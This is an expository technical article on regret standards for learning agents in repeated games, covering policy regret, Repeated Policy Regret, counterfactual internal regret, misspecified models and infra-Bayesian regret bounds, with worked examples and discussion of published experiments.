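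This works because the algorithms are stable, meaning that they react little to the last few rounds. Suppose that changing the learner's last m actions would change the opponent's probabilities by at most S in total, summed over all T rounds. Then

policy regret ≤ external regret + C × S,

where C depends on the table of payoffs. The term C × S bounds the effect of the opponent's reaction on the comparator's payoff. Without that reaction, the comparison is the same as for external regret.

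With a learning rate of about 1/√T, exponential weights changes its probabilities by order 1/√T per round. Changing the actions in m rounds therefore shifts the probabilities by order m/√T, and S is of order m√T. The same holds for EXP3. With m = 10 and a million rounds, the last ten actions can shift the opponent's probabilities by only about one percentage point. *Competing Against Adaptive Agents by Minimizing Counterfactual Notions of Regret* (Marinov, 2021) contrasts this with the adversarial setting, where low policy regret requires different algorithms.

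However, this theorem uses a weaker definition of policy regret. In each round, the comparator's history contains the fixed action for only the last m rounds and the learner's own actions before that. This makes no difference if the opponent's memory is limited to m rounds. But an opponent using exponential weights responds slowly and to the whole history, so the definition leaves out most of its response to the fixed action.

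The game from the previous section, in which Up against Left is the only Nash equilibrium, shows how much this can matter. If both players use exponential weights, the row player soon settles on Up, which always yields 1 more than Down, and the column player settles on Left, so each gets 1 per round. If the row player had played Down from the start, the column player would have learned to play Right, and the row player would have averaged nearly 2. The row player's policy regret measured from the first round is therefore about T. Under the weaker definition it is small, because after only m rounds of Down the column player would still be playing Left.

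### Policy equilibrium

When all players have low external regret, their play leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is defined with the others' play held fixed when one player deviates. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* defines a counterpart, the policy equilibrium, in which the other player may react to the deviation.

In the simplest case, each player remembers one round. In each round an umpire draws a pair of reaction rules, one for each player, and each rule gives that player's next action as a function of the other's last action. Following these rules produces a random sequence of action pairs with certain long-run frequencies. If a player switches to a fixed action, the other player's rules respond to that action instead. The distribution over rules is a policy equilibrium if, for some such long-run frequencies, neither player would gain from such a switch. When both players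 have low policy regret, their play approaches the set of policy equilibria.

Every coarse correlated equilibrium is also a policy equilibrium, because the rules may ignore the other player's last action. The following game has a policy equilibrium that is not a coarse correlated equilibrium:

| | Column plays c | Column plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays a | 3/4, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays b | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

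The column player responds to a with c in the next round, and to b with d. If the row player always plays a, it gets 3/4 per round. Switching to b would earn 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards, so their play is a policy equilibrium. It isn't a coarse correlated equilibrium, because b would earn 1 per round if the column player kept playing c. A row player with low external regret gets at most about 1/2 per round, which it can achieve by alternating between a and b.

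The alternating player has no external regret but a policy regret of about T/4. The paper's abstract says that in games, play with no external regret also has no policy regret, but this holds only if the opponent is stable. This column player is not stable, because it reacts fully to the last move. It also gets 1 whatever happens, so it has no reason to reward a and punish b.

There are more policy equilibria than coarse correlated equilibria, so knowing that play approaches a policy equilibrium narrows down the outcome less. The paper leaves open whether guarantees for coarse correlated equilibria, such as the 5/2 bound on total cost in congestion games with linear costs, extend to policy equilibria. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers asked for concrete situations in which minimising policy regret would lead to better results, since external regret works in many applications, including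 some with adaptive adversaries.

### Comparators that respond to history

In a repeated game, the most interesting alternatives to the learner's play are often conditional strategies. In 2005, Zinkevich proposed Response Regret, which uses strategies that depend on the whole history. Liu and colleagues explain that this makes the minimisation problem convex, but the memory needed to store a strategy grows exponentially with the length of play. With two players and two actions each, there are about 10¹² possible histories after 20 rounds.

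Liu and colleagues propose Repeated Policy Regret, or RP-Regret. A strategy for round t gives the probability of each action after every possible history. Let π be the learner's sequence of strategies, σ the opponents' sequence, and J(π, σ) the learner's expected total loss when everyone follows these strategies from the first round. Then

RP-Regret = J(π, σ) − min over π̂ in C of J(π̂, σ),

where C is the set of permitted comparators. The opponents' strategies stay the same, but their actions can change, because the comparator creates a different history.

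If both players use tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, each has an RP-Regret of only 0.4, the gain from defecting in the last round, but an external regret of 0.4T. If both always defect, each has an RP-Regret of zero, since no strategy does better against constant defection. Low RP-Regret therefore allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it, while low external regret rules it out in this game.

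### Why the comparator has to change slowly and forget

Liu and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee low RP-Regret unless C is limited. A comparator that may change freely from round to round can follow the best sequence of actions in hindsight, and every learner has large regret against such a comparator on some sequence of losses.

They therefore require the comparator's total change over T rounds to grow more slowly than T. The change from one round to the next is the largest difference in the probability of any action after any history. But this isn't enough if the comparator remembers the whole history. The length of the history identifies the round, so a single unchanging strategy can specify the best action for every round. So the comparator must also have imperfect memory.

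### How one round of memory can preserve information

The opponent has to forget too, and a limit on how many rounds it remembers is not enough. Liu and colleagues show this with a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner gets 3 if both players cooperate, 1 if both defect, 4 if only the learner defects and 0 if only the opponent does. The opponent has two extra actions, M₁ and M₂, against which the learner gets nothing. It opens with one of them and then follows a rule that depends only on the previous round:

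- after playing M₁, it copies the learner's last move;
- after playing M₂, it does the opposite of the learner's last move;
- after cooperating or defecting, it repeats its own last move.

The learner's first move therefore determines what the opponent does from round 2 onwards. The right first move is to cooperate against M₁ and to defect against M₂. The learner must move before it sees which of the two the opponent has chosen, so against at least one of them, the opponent defects from round 2 on with probability at least 1/2. The learner then averages at most 2.5 per round from round 2 on. A comparator that always makes the right first move gets at least 3 per round over the same rounds, so RP-Regret is at least (T − 1)/2.

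This reproduces the irreversible first move from the impossibility theorem for policy regret, with an opponent that remembers only one round. The opponent uses its own last move to record what happened earlier. It doesn't have to be malicious, because a learner that can't tell which of the two openings it faces must do badly against at least one of them.

Liu and colleagues require an opponent's memory to fade exponentially. If two histories agree on the last L rounds, the probability of any action after one may be at most 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)) times its probability after the other, where γ is a constant below 1. With γ = 1/8, this factor is 8/7 for histories that end differently, 64/63 for those that share the last round, and 512/511 for those that share the last two. Under this condition, an opponent can't reliably copy its own last move, so any information it tries to pass forward gradually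 disappears.

Opponents here may react to recent rounds, within limits, but must forget the distant past. The theorem about stable algorithms requires nearly the opposite, since it allows opponents to remember the distant past as long as they hardly react to recent rounds.

### Three algorithms

Even with fading memories, RP-Regret is hard to minimise. The probability of a history is a product of probabilities from many rounds, so the loss isn't a convex function of the learner's strategies, and standard methods may fail. Liu and colleagues offer three algorithms, all of which use the opponents' complete strategies from past rounds, including what the opponents would have done after histories that never occurred. Earlier researchers had found that low regret can be impossible in repeated games without this information.

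One algorithm assumes access to an oracle, a subroutine that can minimise non-convex functions. It divides play into blocks and restarts in each to track a comparator that changes slowly. In each round, it adds random noise to the losses so far in the block and uses the oracle to find the strategy with the lowest total. If the comparator's total change is at most P, the regret is of order T^0.8 × P^0.2, plus errors from the oracle and from ignoring the distant past. The algorithm may be impractical, but it shows that slow change in the comparator and exponential forgetting on both sides are sufficient for learning in principle.

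Another algorithm minimises a simpler quantity, Local RP-Regret. The comparator now departs from the learner's strategy in a single round and then returns to it, and the regret adds up the effects of such departures over all rounds. The loss is linear in the strategy for any one round, so the learner can use gradient descent. For two players with two actions each, the bound on average regret is of order

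4^(m+1) × √(P/T) + (5γ)^(m+1),

where m is the number of past rounds the algorithm takes into account. With γ = 1/8 and P = 1, reducing both terms to 0.01 requires m = 9 and about 10¹⁶ rounds, even without the factors that the bound leaves out.

The remaining algorithm minimises RP-Regret itself without an oracle. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the method treats the repeated game as a Markov game, in which the players move between states, each a record of the last M rounds. The learner chooses an occupancy measure, which sets how often each combination of state and actions should occur in the long run. The average loss is linear in these frequencies.

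However, the frequencies also depend on the opponents' strategies, which the learner sees only after it has chosen. The algorithm therefore treats consistency with those strategies as a constraint that changes from round to round, and the proof limits the loss from violating it. Average regret falls below ε after about D/ε⁴ rounds, where D is the total change in the strategies of the comparator and the opponents, so the opponents must also change slowly. Every player must also give every action at least some fixed positive probability after every history.

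### Subgame perfect equilibrium

RP-Regret is related to equilibria of the whole repeated game. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy after any history, including histories that never occur in equilibrium. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

Liu and colleagues consider players who all have low RP-Regret over a fixed number of rounds and play every action with at least some minimum probability. If the players repeat the same sequence of strategies forever, they are approximately in a subgame perfect equilibrium, provided that deviations can change only slowly. Low Local RP-Regret against comparators that can change arbitrarily fast would remove this restriction, but none of the three algorithms achieves it. A separate algorithm computes a correlated version of the equilibrium without the restriction, with an error of order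 T^(−2/7) after T iterations.

The result concerns games repeated forever. If a game has only one Nash equilibrium and the players repeat it a known, finite number of times, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is to play that equilibrium in every round.

### The Stag Hunt experiments

Liu and colleagues tested the local algorithm on a Stag Hunt, in which hunting stag pays best if both players do it, while hunting hare is safer:

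| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.8 |
| Hare | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Stag against Stag and Hare against Hare are both Nash equilibria. Stag is the better choice only if the other player chooses it with probability above 2/3.

In the experiments, both players used the local algorithm with a learning rate of 0.01 and a memory of one, two or three rounds. Liu and colleagues plotted the average payoff over 10,000 runs of 100,000 iterations each, starting from random strategies. They report that the players reached the Stag equilibrium more often. For comparison, players without memory who gradually adjust towards the better action reach Stag only if their initial probabilities of playing it add up to more than 4/3. From random starting points, they reach it in 2/9 of cases, and the average payoff is about 0.61.

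This partly answers the reviewer's question, but the evidence is limited. Both players used the same algorithm, and Liu and colleagues leave the proof that minimising RP-Regret leads to better equilibria to future work. The Stag equilibrium also has no external regret, so the experiments test which equilibrium the players find, not whether they can sustain cooperation that low external regret rules out, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

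### Games with hidden states

In reinforcement learning, a learner's actions change the state of its environment. Marinov notes that policy regret is already the usual measure there, because researchers compare the learner's reward with what the best policy would have earned by itself. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* adds an opponent and a state that neither player fully observes. In each of T episodes, the opponent chooses its policy as a fixed function of the learner's last m policies. The learner is compared with the best fixed policy, played against the response that the opponent would eventually settle on.

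Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best possible policy regret grows as √(dT), where d measures how many policies in a row can each reveal something the earlier data did not. The upper bound also contains factors for the length of an episode and the difficulty of estimating the model. The lower bound holds even if the learner's observations reveal the state and the opponent never reacts.

This improves on the T^(2/3) rate for bandit learners facing an adversary with bounded memory, because the opponent's response function here is fixed, while the proof of the T^(2/3) bound relies on losses that drift over time. The learner can pick the most favourable model that fits its data and play the best policy for that model until the data contradict the model or the current phase reaches its maximum length. This maximum doubles with each phase, so the learner switches policies rarely. The opponent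 takes at most m episodes to adjust to each switch, so memory adds only a term of order m log T when episodes have fixed length.

A small change in the learner's apparent behaviour must cause only a small change in the opponent's response. This excludes an opponent that always plays an exact best reply, since it may switch abruptly when two actions are equally good. The observations must also reveal enough about the hidden state. The result extends to opponents whose memory is unlimited but fades geometrically.

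### Whether the conditions exclude the opponents that matter

One objection to these results is that many important opponents don't forget. A trading partner may never forgive a betrayal, and a player's reputation can outlast any fixed number of rounds. An opponent that learns by exponential weights gives the first round as much weight as the most recent one, so its memory doesn't fade. One could treat its successive probabilities as a fixed sequence of strategies, but RP-Regret would then leave out how the opponent would have learned from a different history, just as external regret leaves out how it would have reacted.

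Liu and colleagues reply that some forgetting is necessary, as the game with M₁ and M₂ shows, and that several regularised learning algorithms forget exponentially. Exponential forgetting also keeps computation manageable, because the number of past rounds that matter grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. They call their condition "almost necessary" because the only imperfect memories it excludes are those with γ = 1.

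However, the guarantees for the oracle and local algorithms require much faster forgetting. With two players, γ can be at most 1/8. The opponent's probability of cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma can then vary by at most 1/15 between any two histories, for example from 7/15 to 8/15. Cooperating lowers the learner's current payoff by at least 0.2 and raises its expected payoff in the next round by at most 0.8/15, or about 0.05. The effects on later rounds are too small to make up the difference. Always defecting is therefore the best strategy against every opponent that meets this condition, so these two guarantees don't cover the kind of cooperation that motivates RP-Regret.

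The algorithm based on occupancy measures allows more responsive opponents, such as one that plays tit-for-tat but makes the wrong move 1% of the time. If both players play this way, the effect of any early move largely disappears within a few hundred rounds. The general bound in the proof ensures this only after about 10⁶¹ rounds, so a sharper analysis might make the algorithm's guarantee useful against such opponents.

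## Which standard suits an agent whose model may be wrong

An agent can be wrong about how quickly its opponents forget, or about anything else in its model. The model is misspecified if none of its hypotheses describes the true environment, which is probably the normal case outside games and simulations. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who studies learning agents, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a complete description of the world doesn't fit inside the agent, because the world contains the agent itself and other agents just as complex. A Bayesian agent that considers only hypotheses it can compute is in effect certain that the world is simple enough for it to compute.

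Algorithms for external and swap regret don't need hypotheses, which makes them attractive for an agent whose model may be wrong. But each standard of regret reveals only some of the errors in a model.

### Four ways for a model to be wrong

A model may have the wrong outcome frequencies. Suppose a commuter decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it has a loss of 0.3, and leaving it at home has a loss of 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. It rains on 20% of days, but she considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of rain is 0.1% or that it is 50%, and she starts with even odds between them. After 100 days, 20 of them rainy, Bayes's rule gives odds of about 10³⁰ to 1 for the second hypothesis, because so much rain is nearly impossible under the first. From then on she carries the umbrella every day and loses 0.3, while leaving it at home would have an average loss of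 0.2. Her external regret is therefore 0.1 per day. Exponential weights on the two actions would have come within 0.017 per day of the better one over 10,000 days, without any model of the rain.

A model may also miss a pattern that the agent's own choices track. Suppose the commuter can drive as well. She carries the umbrella when her barometer falls, which is half the time, and otherwise takes nothing. Her model says that a falling barometer means light rain, but it means a storm:

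| Barometer | Nothing | Umbrella | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Steady | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

She loses 0.3 per day on average, while the best fixed action, driving, loses 0.4, so her external regret is −0.1 per day. But driving whenever she carried the umbrella would have saved 0.2 per day on half the days, so her swap regret is 0.1 per day. If she ignored the barometer and always drove, her swap regret would be zero even though using the barometer could halve her loss, because swap regret can reveal only patterns that her choices already reflect.

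The third kind of error is to overlook how actions affect later losses. Suppose a shop charges a high or low price each day, and its rival plays tit-for-tat, starting high and then copying the shop's last price. The shop earns 5 if both prices are high and 3 if both are low. If they differ, it earns 7 with the low price and 1 with the high one. A shop that always charges the low price, like a player who always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, has no external or swap regret. But after the first day it earns 3 a day, while always charging the high price would earn 5.

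Finally, an action may do irreversible harm. Suppose a firm signs a contract on its first day that it has modeled as harmless, and then has a loss of 1 every day whatever it does. This is the situation in the impossibility theorem, so the harm shows up only in policy regret, and no learner can guarantee that its policy regret will stay small.

The table shows the average regret per round in the long run, with policy regret measured against constant actions:

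| Error | External | Swap | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong frequency of rain | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Storms mistaken for light rain | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Rival's reaction overlooked | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Irreversible contract | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### When the agent's own data confirm the error

The shop's error can persist however much data it collects. Suppose the shop assumes that the rival charges the high price with some fixed probability q, and starts by treating all values of q as equally likely. The low price is best for every q, so the shop always charges it. The rival charges the high price on the first day and never again. After 100 days the shop puts the chance of a high price at 2/102, or about 2%, and its forecasts keep getting better. The shop sees no sign that the rival is reacting.

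Random experiments don't help by themselves. If the shop tries the high price on 5% of days, the rival does too, each time one day later. The shop's estimate of q settles at 5%, which matches the frequency exactly. The shop's records now show that the rival's price was high after every experiment and at no other time, but the shop can't learn from this pattern if it considers only hypotheses with a fixed q.

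A shop that also considered the copying hypothesis would be in a better position because it would have a reason to test whether its rival copies. As long as it charged only the low price, it couldn't distinguish a rival that copies from one that simply charges the low price after the first day. Charging the high price for one day would cost it 2 and show which rival it faced.

### What the record of play can prove

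An auditor with a complete record of losses and actions can calculate external and swap regret without the learner's beliefs or code, or a model of the environment. An agent therefore has good reason to monitor its own swap regret even if it relies on a model for its decisions. If swap regret keeps growing in proportion to T, the agent is making a mistake that it could correct without a better model. Low swap regret also limits what a strategic opponent can gain from the agent.

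Under bandit feedback, the auditor has to estimate the losses of the actions the agent didn't take, which can take a very long time. The pricing test needed about 85 million rounds.

An auditor can't determine policy regret from the record of play alone, and also needs the opponent's rule, a reliable simulator or a long enough experiment. For the same reason, a shop with zero swap regret can't conclude that its model of the rival is right.

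### Counterfactual internal regret in place of shared beliefs

Economists who design contracts or tests often assume a common prior: the designer and the other party start with the same probabilities for the unknown facts. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) replaces this assumption with a limit on the other party's regret.

In one example, a drug company designs a trial for each new drug and a regulator decides whether to approve it. The regulator wants to approve good drugs and reject bad ones, and the company wants every drug approved. Suppose one drug in three is good and both sides know this. Without a trial, the regulator rejects everything. With a fully revealing trial, it approves a third of the drugs. The company does best with a trial that recommends approval for every good drug and half of the bad ones. A recommended drug is then equally likely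 to be good or bad, so the regulator might as well approve it, and two thirds of all drugs get through.

Now suppose that the drugs arrive in an arbitrary sequence and both sides learn each drug's quality afterwards. The company wants low policy regret against using the same trial every time, because the regulator responds to its trials. It can't guarantee this without assumptions about the regulator. Camara and colleagues show that assuming the regulator has low external regret isn't enough, because the regulator may have private information and use it selectively.

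In a simplified case, two trials, X and Y, both reveal nothing, but the regulator can tell good drugs from bad by itself. If the company always uses Y, the regulator approves exactly the good drugs. If the company always uses X, the regulator rejects everything. Rejecting everything is right two times in three and approving everything only one time in three, so the regulator has neither external nor internal regret. Yet the company loses one approval for every three drugs by using X instead of Y. Camara and colleagues compare this to giving a tortoise and a hare an hour to run a mile, where the tortoise has to hurry but the hare can waste most of the hour.

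Counterfactual internal regret sets a harder target for an informed regulator. Let Iₜ list the trial in round t, the regulator's response, and the responses it would have given in that round if the company had used each single trial throughout. With pₜ as the trial, rₜ as the response, yₜ as the drug's quality and U as the regulator's payoff,

counterfactual internal regret = max over h of (1/T) Σₜ [U(h(Iₜ), pₜ, yₜ) − U(rₜ, pₜ, yₜ)],

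where h can be any function from these lists to responses. In the example, the regulator's response under Y shows which drugs are good. Copying that response under X would make the regulator right every time instead of two times in three, so its counterfactual internal regret is 1/3 per drug.

If this regret vanishes, the company can make its own policy regret vanish too, under some restrictions on the game. It makes calibrated forecasts of drug quality, treats each forecast as the common prior, and chooses the trial that does best even if the regulator makes small mistakes. This works if the company can find out how the regulator would respond to every trial, or if the regulator knows no more than the company. If the regulator may know more, some regret can remain no matter how long play lasts.

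The company's trials never depend on the regulator's past responses, so ordinary and policy regret are the same for the regulator, and it has no strategic reason to accept high ordinary regret. A Bayesian regulator with well-calibrated beliefs also meets the condition, but the company doesn't have to know those beliefs. However, the standard depends on responses to trials that never took place, so an auditor can't check it from the record alone. If the regulator were a program, the auditor could rerun it on the same drugs with different trials.

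### Policy regret and wrong assumptions about memory

Policy regret suits the shop's needs because it measures how much more the shop would have earned under another pricing policy, including the effect of the rival's responses. The shop can estimate this by mini-batching, which means holding each price for a block of days. Against the copying rival, five-day blocks are long enough to show that the high price earns more.

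But the length of the blocks depends on an assumption about the rival's memory. Suppose the shop uses blocks of 30 days, but the rival charges the high price only if the shop has done so for the last 365 days. The shop sees no reaction unless it happens to choose the high price in 13 blocks in a row. Otherwise the high price earns 1 per day in every block and the low price earns 3, so the shop will probably settle on the low price, and its data will again fit its mistaken assumption. Always charging the high price would have earned 1 per day in the first year and 5 afterwards, so policy regret approaches 2 per day.

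A longer experiment would reveal the reaction, but it would cost the shop 2 per day for a year, and no finite experiment can rule out an even slower reaction. Policy regret is therefore the right measure of this kind of error, but an agent that doubts its model must also doubt its estimate of policy regret.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a different response to misspecification, infra-Bayesianism, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). It builds on imprecise probability, which uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. A hypothesis can then describe some features of the environment and leave the rest open. For example, a robot might have exact probabilities for how objects move but only a range of possibilities for how people behave. Such a hypothesis can be true even if the agent could never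 describe the whole environment.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define regret for these hypotheses. A hypothesis M gives each action a a convex set M(a) of probability distributions over observations. In every round the environment may use any distribution in the set, and its choice may depend on the whole history. If r(a, o) is the reward for action a and observation o, the value that M guarantees for a is

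f(a) = min over μ in M(a) of E[r(a, o)], with o drawn from μ.

The regret of a learner against M is

max over environments consistent with M of {T × max over a of f(a) − E[Σₜ r(aₜ, oₜ)]}.

The first term is what the learner could have secured if it had known M from the start and prepared for the worst environment that M allows, and the second is what the learner earned.

An "action" here can be a plan for a whole episode, such as charging one price for a week. Against the copying rival, a week at the high price earns at least 1 + 6 × 5 = 31, whatever the shop did before, and a week at the low price earns at least 21. A hypothesis that consists only of these two minimums guarantees 31 per week. A shop that always charges the low price earns 21, so its regret relative to this hypothesis is 10 per week. To keep its regret low, the shop has to discover the high price, even though the hypothesis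 doesn't describe how the rival sets prices.

This resembles policy regret, because the benchmark evaluates each plan with the reactions it would cause, but it uses the worst reactions the hypothesis allows instead of the actual ones. If the rival takes a year to respond, the claim about 31 is false. A weaker hypothesis, that a week earns at least 7 at the high price and 21 at the low one, is still true. The most it guarantees is 21 per week, so the shop that always charges the low price has no regret against it, even though the shop's policy regret is nearly 14 per week.

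The benchmark also differs from a hindsight benchmark because it doesn't depend on the losses other actions would have had in the actual rounds. An auditor who accepts a hypothesis needs only the learner's total reward to compare with the value the hypothesis guarantees. The record can refute a hypothesis, for instance if a week at the high price earns only 10, but it can't prove that a hypothesis will remain true.

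The worst case is better than it sounds, because several hypotheses can be true at once. A learner with low regret against all of them earns at least about as much as the best guarantee among the true ones. If the environment is favorable in a way that some hypothesis captures, the learner has to take advantage of it.

### Learning with sets of environments

With a short list of actions, an external-regret learner already meets this standard. In every round, action a has an expected reward of at least f(a), whatever the history. The best fixed action therefore earns at least T times the guaranteed value, and the learner falls short of that by at most its external regret. This holds for every true hypothesis at once, including those the learner has never considered.

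New methods are needed when each action is a plan for a long episode. With 10 states, 5 moves and 10 steps per episode, there are 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, plans that choose a move for each state and step. Appel and Kosoy cite a result that achieving low regret against the best plan in hindsight can require a number of episodes exponential in the episode length. Their benchmark avoids this problem because it is less demanding.

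The algorithm estimates outcomes with a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis corresponds to a bettor, and the algorithm sets odds on the outcomes of every action so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. A bettor with a true hypothesis profits on average whenever the odds contradict it. Since no bettor can own more than the total wealth, the odds can't keep contradicting a true hypothesis forever. With 1,000 hypotheses, there is a 99% probability that the sum of squared errors stays below about 12, however many rounds there are.

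The odds can still be too optimistic without contradicting a true hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that an action earns at least 0.7, the action earns 0.8, and the odds imply 0.9. An extra bettor, who profits when the odds overestimate the reward, limits the total overestimate to order √T.

The algorithm then chooses a mix of actions that either earns nearly the guaranteed value or helps tell the hypotheses apart. Appel and Kosoy measure the difficulty of a problem by the regret that can remain against hypotheses the learner can barely distinguish from its current estimate. If this amount falls at least as fast as some power of the estimation error, and good enough estimates are possible, regret grows no faster than a power of T with an exponent below 1. If it falls more slowly than every power, no learner can achieve such a rate.

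For episodes with H steps, S states and A moves, Appel and Kosoy's regret bound is of order H√(S³AT) over T episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was of order H²(SA)^(1/3) T^(2/3), with one factor of H due to a different scale for rewards. In the example with 10 states, if we use the same reward scale and also ignore constants, both algorithms need about 50 million episodes to reduce average regret to 0.1. To reach 0.01, the new algorithm needs about 5 billion and the old one about 50 billion. The new algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve order √T in this setting.

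### Experiments with an infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal, Azam and colleagues presented the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent, for simple problems without changing states, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026). The agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected reward. If it considers only one probability distribution, it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent, which they confirmed in four test environments.

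After an observation, an agent that plans for the worst case gives each distribution it considers a score with two parts. The first is the reward expected from now on, multiplied by the probability the distribution gave to the observation. The second is the reward the agent would have expected had the observation been different, multiplied by the remaining probability. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and distribution A gave the observation a probability of 50% and B only 1%. Without the second part, B would nearly always look like the worst case, although it predicted the evidence badly. If the reward expected after a different observation is 0.6 under both, A's score is 0.3 + 0.5v, where v is the reward expected from now on under A, and B's is between 0.594 and 0.604. A is then the worst case unless v is above about 0.6.

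In one experiment, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. Arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change every round. The agent always chooses arm 2, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4. Its regret compared with the better arm is at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per round, whereas a Bayesian whose prior favours arm 1 can have a regret of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

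A comparison with an external-regret learner such as EXP3 would have been more informative. By the argument above, EXP3's average reward after a million rounds is also at least 0.4, minus about 0.003. If arm 1 consistently gave 0.7 and arm 2 gave 0.4, EXP3 would learn to choose arm 1, while the infra-Bayesian agent would stay with arm 2 forever.

Another experiment uses Newcomb's problem. One box always contains a reward of 1. A second box contains 10 if a predictor predicts that the agent will take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the agent takes only the second box with probability p, a predictor of accuracy α predicts this choice with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The agent's expected reward is ten times that probability, plus 1 − p, so taking only the second box is better whenever α is above 0.55. The agent found the optimal choice at every accuracy, but it had been given the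 complete rules, so it had nothing to learn.

If this problem is repeated, external and policy regret favor opposite choices. With α = 0.9, an agent that always takes one box averages 9 per round, and one that always takes both averages 2. With the predictions held fixed, taking both boxes would earn 1 more in every round, so the one-box agent has an external regret of 1 per round and the two-box agent has none. If the predictions respond to the agent's policy, the two-box agent has a policy regret of 7 per round.

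The last experiment has two arms that pay 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the better arm also carries a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The reported figures fit runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of this catastrophe per pull. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to the world being risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that choose the action with the highest expected reward:

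| Risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior when most worlds are risky, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds are safe, it gives up 0.4 in nearly every round to avoid a risk that is rarely there.

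These results depend heavily on how wrong the Bayesian's prior is. In a risky world, the chance of catastrophe lowers the better arm's expected reward by 10. A Bayesian that knows which arm is better, and thinks the world is risky with probability w, expects 0.7 − 10w from the better arm and 0.3 from the other. It avoids the trap if w is above 4%, so a Bayesian with even odds on the two kinds of world would have been cautious. The experiment shows that an agent can be safe without choosing a prior, but a moderately cautious prior would have been enough here.

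### Whether the guarantee is too weak

In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), David Matolcsi argues that low infra-Bayesian regret still allows foolish behaviour. In his example, an agent incurs a loss of 10 whenever it observes a 1, and an additional loss of 1 whenever it plays Y instead of X. Its actions don't affect what it observes, so Y is always a mistake. Each of its hypotheses gives a fixed range for the probability of observing a 1 after each action.

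Suppose a learner plays Y for as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, and switches permanently to X after the first break in the pattern. If a hypothesis keeps the probability of a 1 clearly below 100%, a long alternating sequence is very unlikely. If a hypothesis allows a 1 in nearly every round, the learner loses about 10 per round in the worst environment and only 5 + 1 = 6 in the alternating one. The learner therefore has almost no extra regret against any of the hypotheses, even though it will make the mistake of playing Y forever if the real observations alternate.

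Better hypotheses can rule out such flaws without describing the environment completely. Suppose a flawed learner plays Y as long as the 1s it sees fall in exactly the rounds whose number has no square factor above 1, which are about 60.8% of all rounds. The hypothesis "every fourth and every ninth observation is 0" is true of this sequence and allows 1s in at most 66.7% of rounds. If the extra 1s appeared, the learner would lose about 0.59 per round, less than the 1 it loses by playing Y. The flawed learner therefore does worse on this sequence than in an environment with as many 1s as possible, which gives it regret against this hypothesis. Matolcsi sees this as a real improvement on classical theory, but doubts that anyone can specify a set of hypotheses that is rich enough and still fits inside an agent.

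His example of the problem is an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns. If enough good things then happen that none of its hypotheses can explain, the regret bound no longer guarantees that the agent will avoid the stove.

A defender of the theory replied in the comments that an agent has to explore, and that early chemists also did things that looked foolish. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already explored by burning its hand many times, and that unrelated good luck shouldn't undo the lesson. The defender conceded that the regret bound alone doesn't rule out touching the stove again, but argued that natural algorithms follow the best plan for some plausible hypothesis, so they would touch the stove only if such a plan included it. The defender also suggested a stricter requirement that the agent's behaviour converge to a plan that stays optimal under small random errors, but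 withdrew it because several hypotheses can be true at once and have different optimal plans.

The reply makes the behaviour seem unlikely in practice, but Matolcsi's point about the guarantee still holds. In his alternating example, external regret reveals the flaw immediately, because playing X would have saved 1 in every round with the same observations. An external-regret learner would avoid the flaw and still meet the infra-Bayesian standard, since there are only two actions. But if it chose its price day by day against the copying rival, it would give up the high price. An agent that knows its actions don't affect later observations can therefore safely require low external regret as well, but one that suspects they do may lose more by adding this requirement than by leaving it out.
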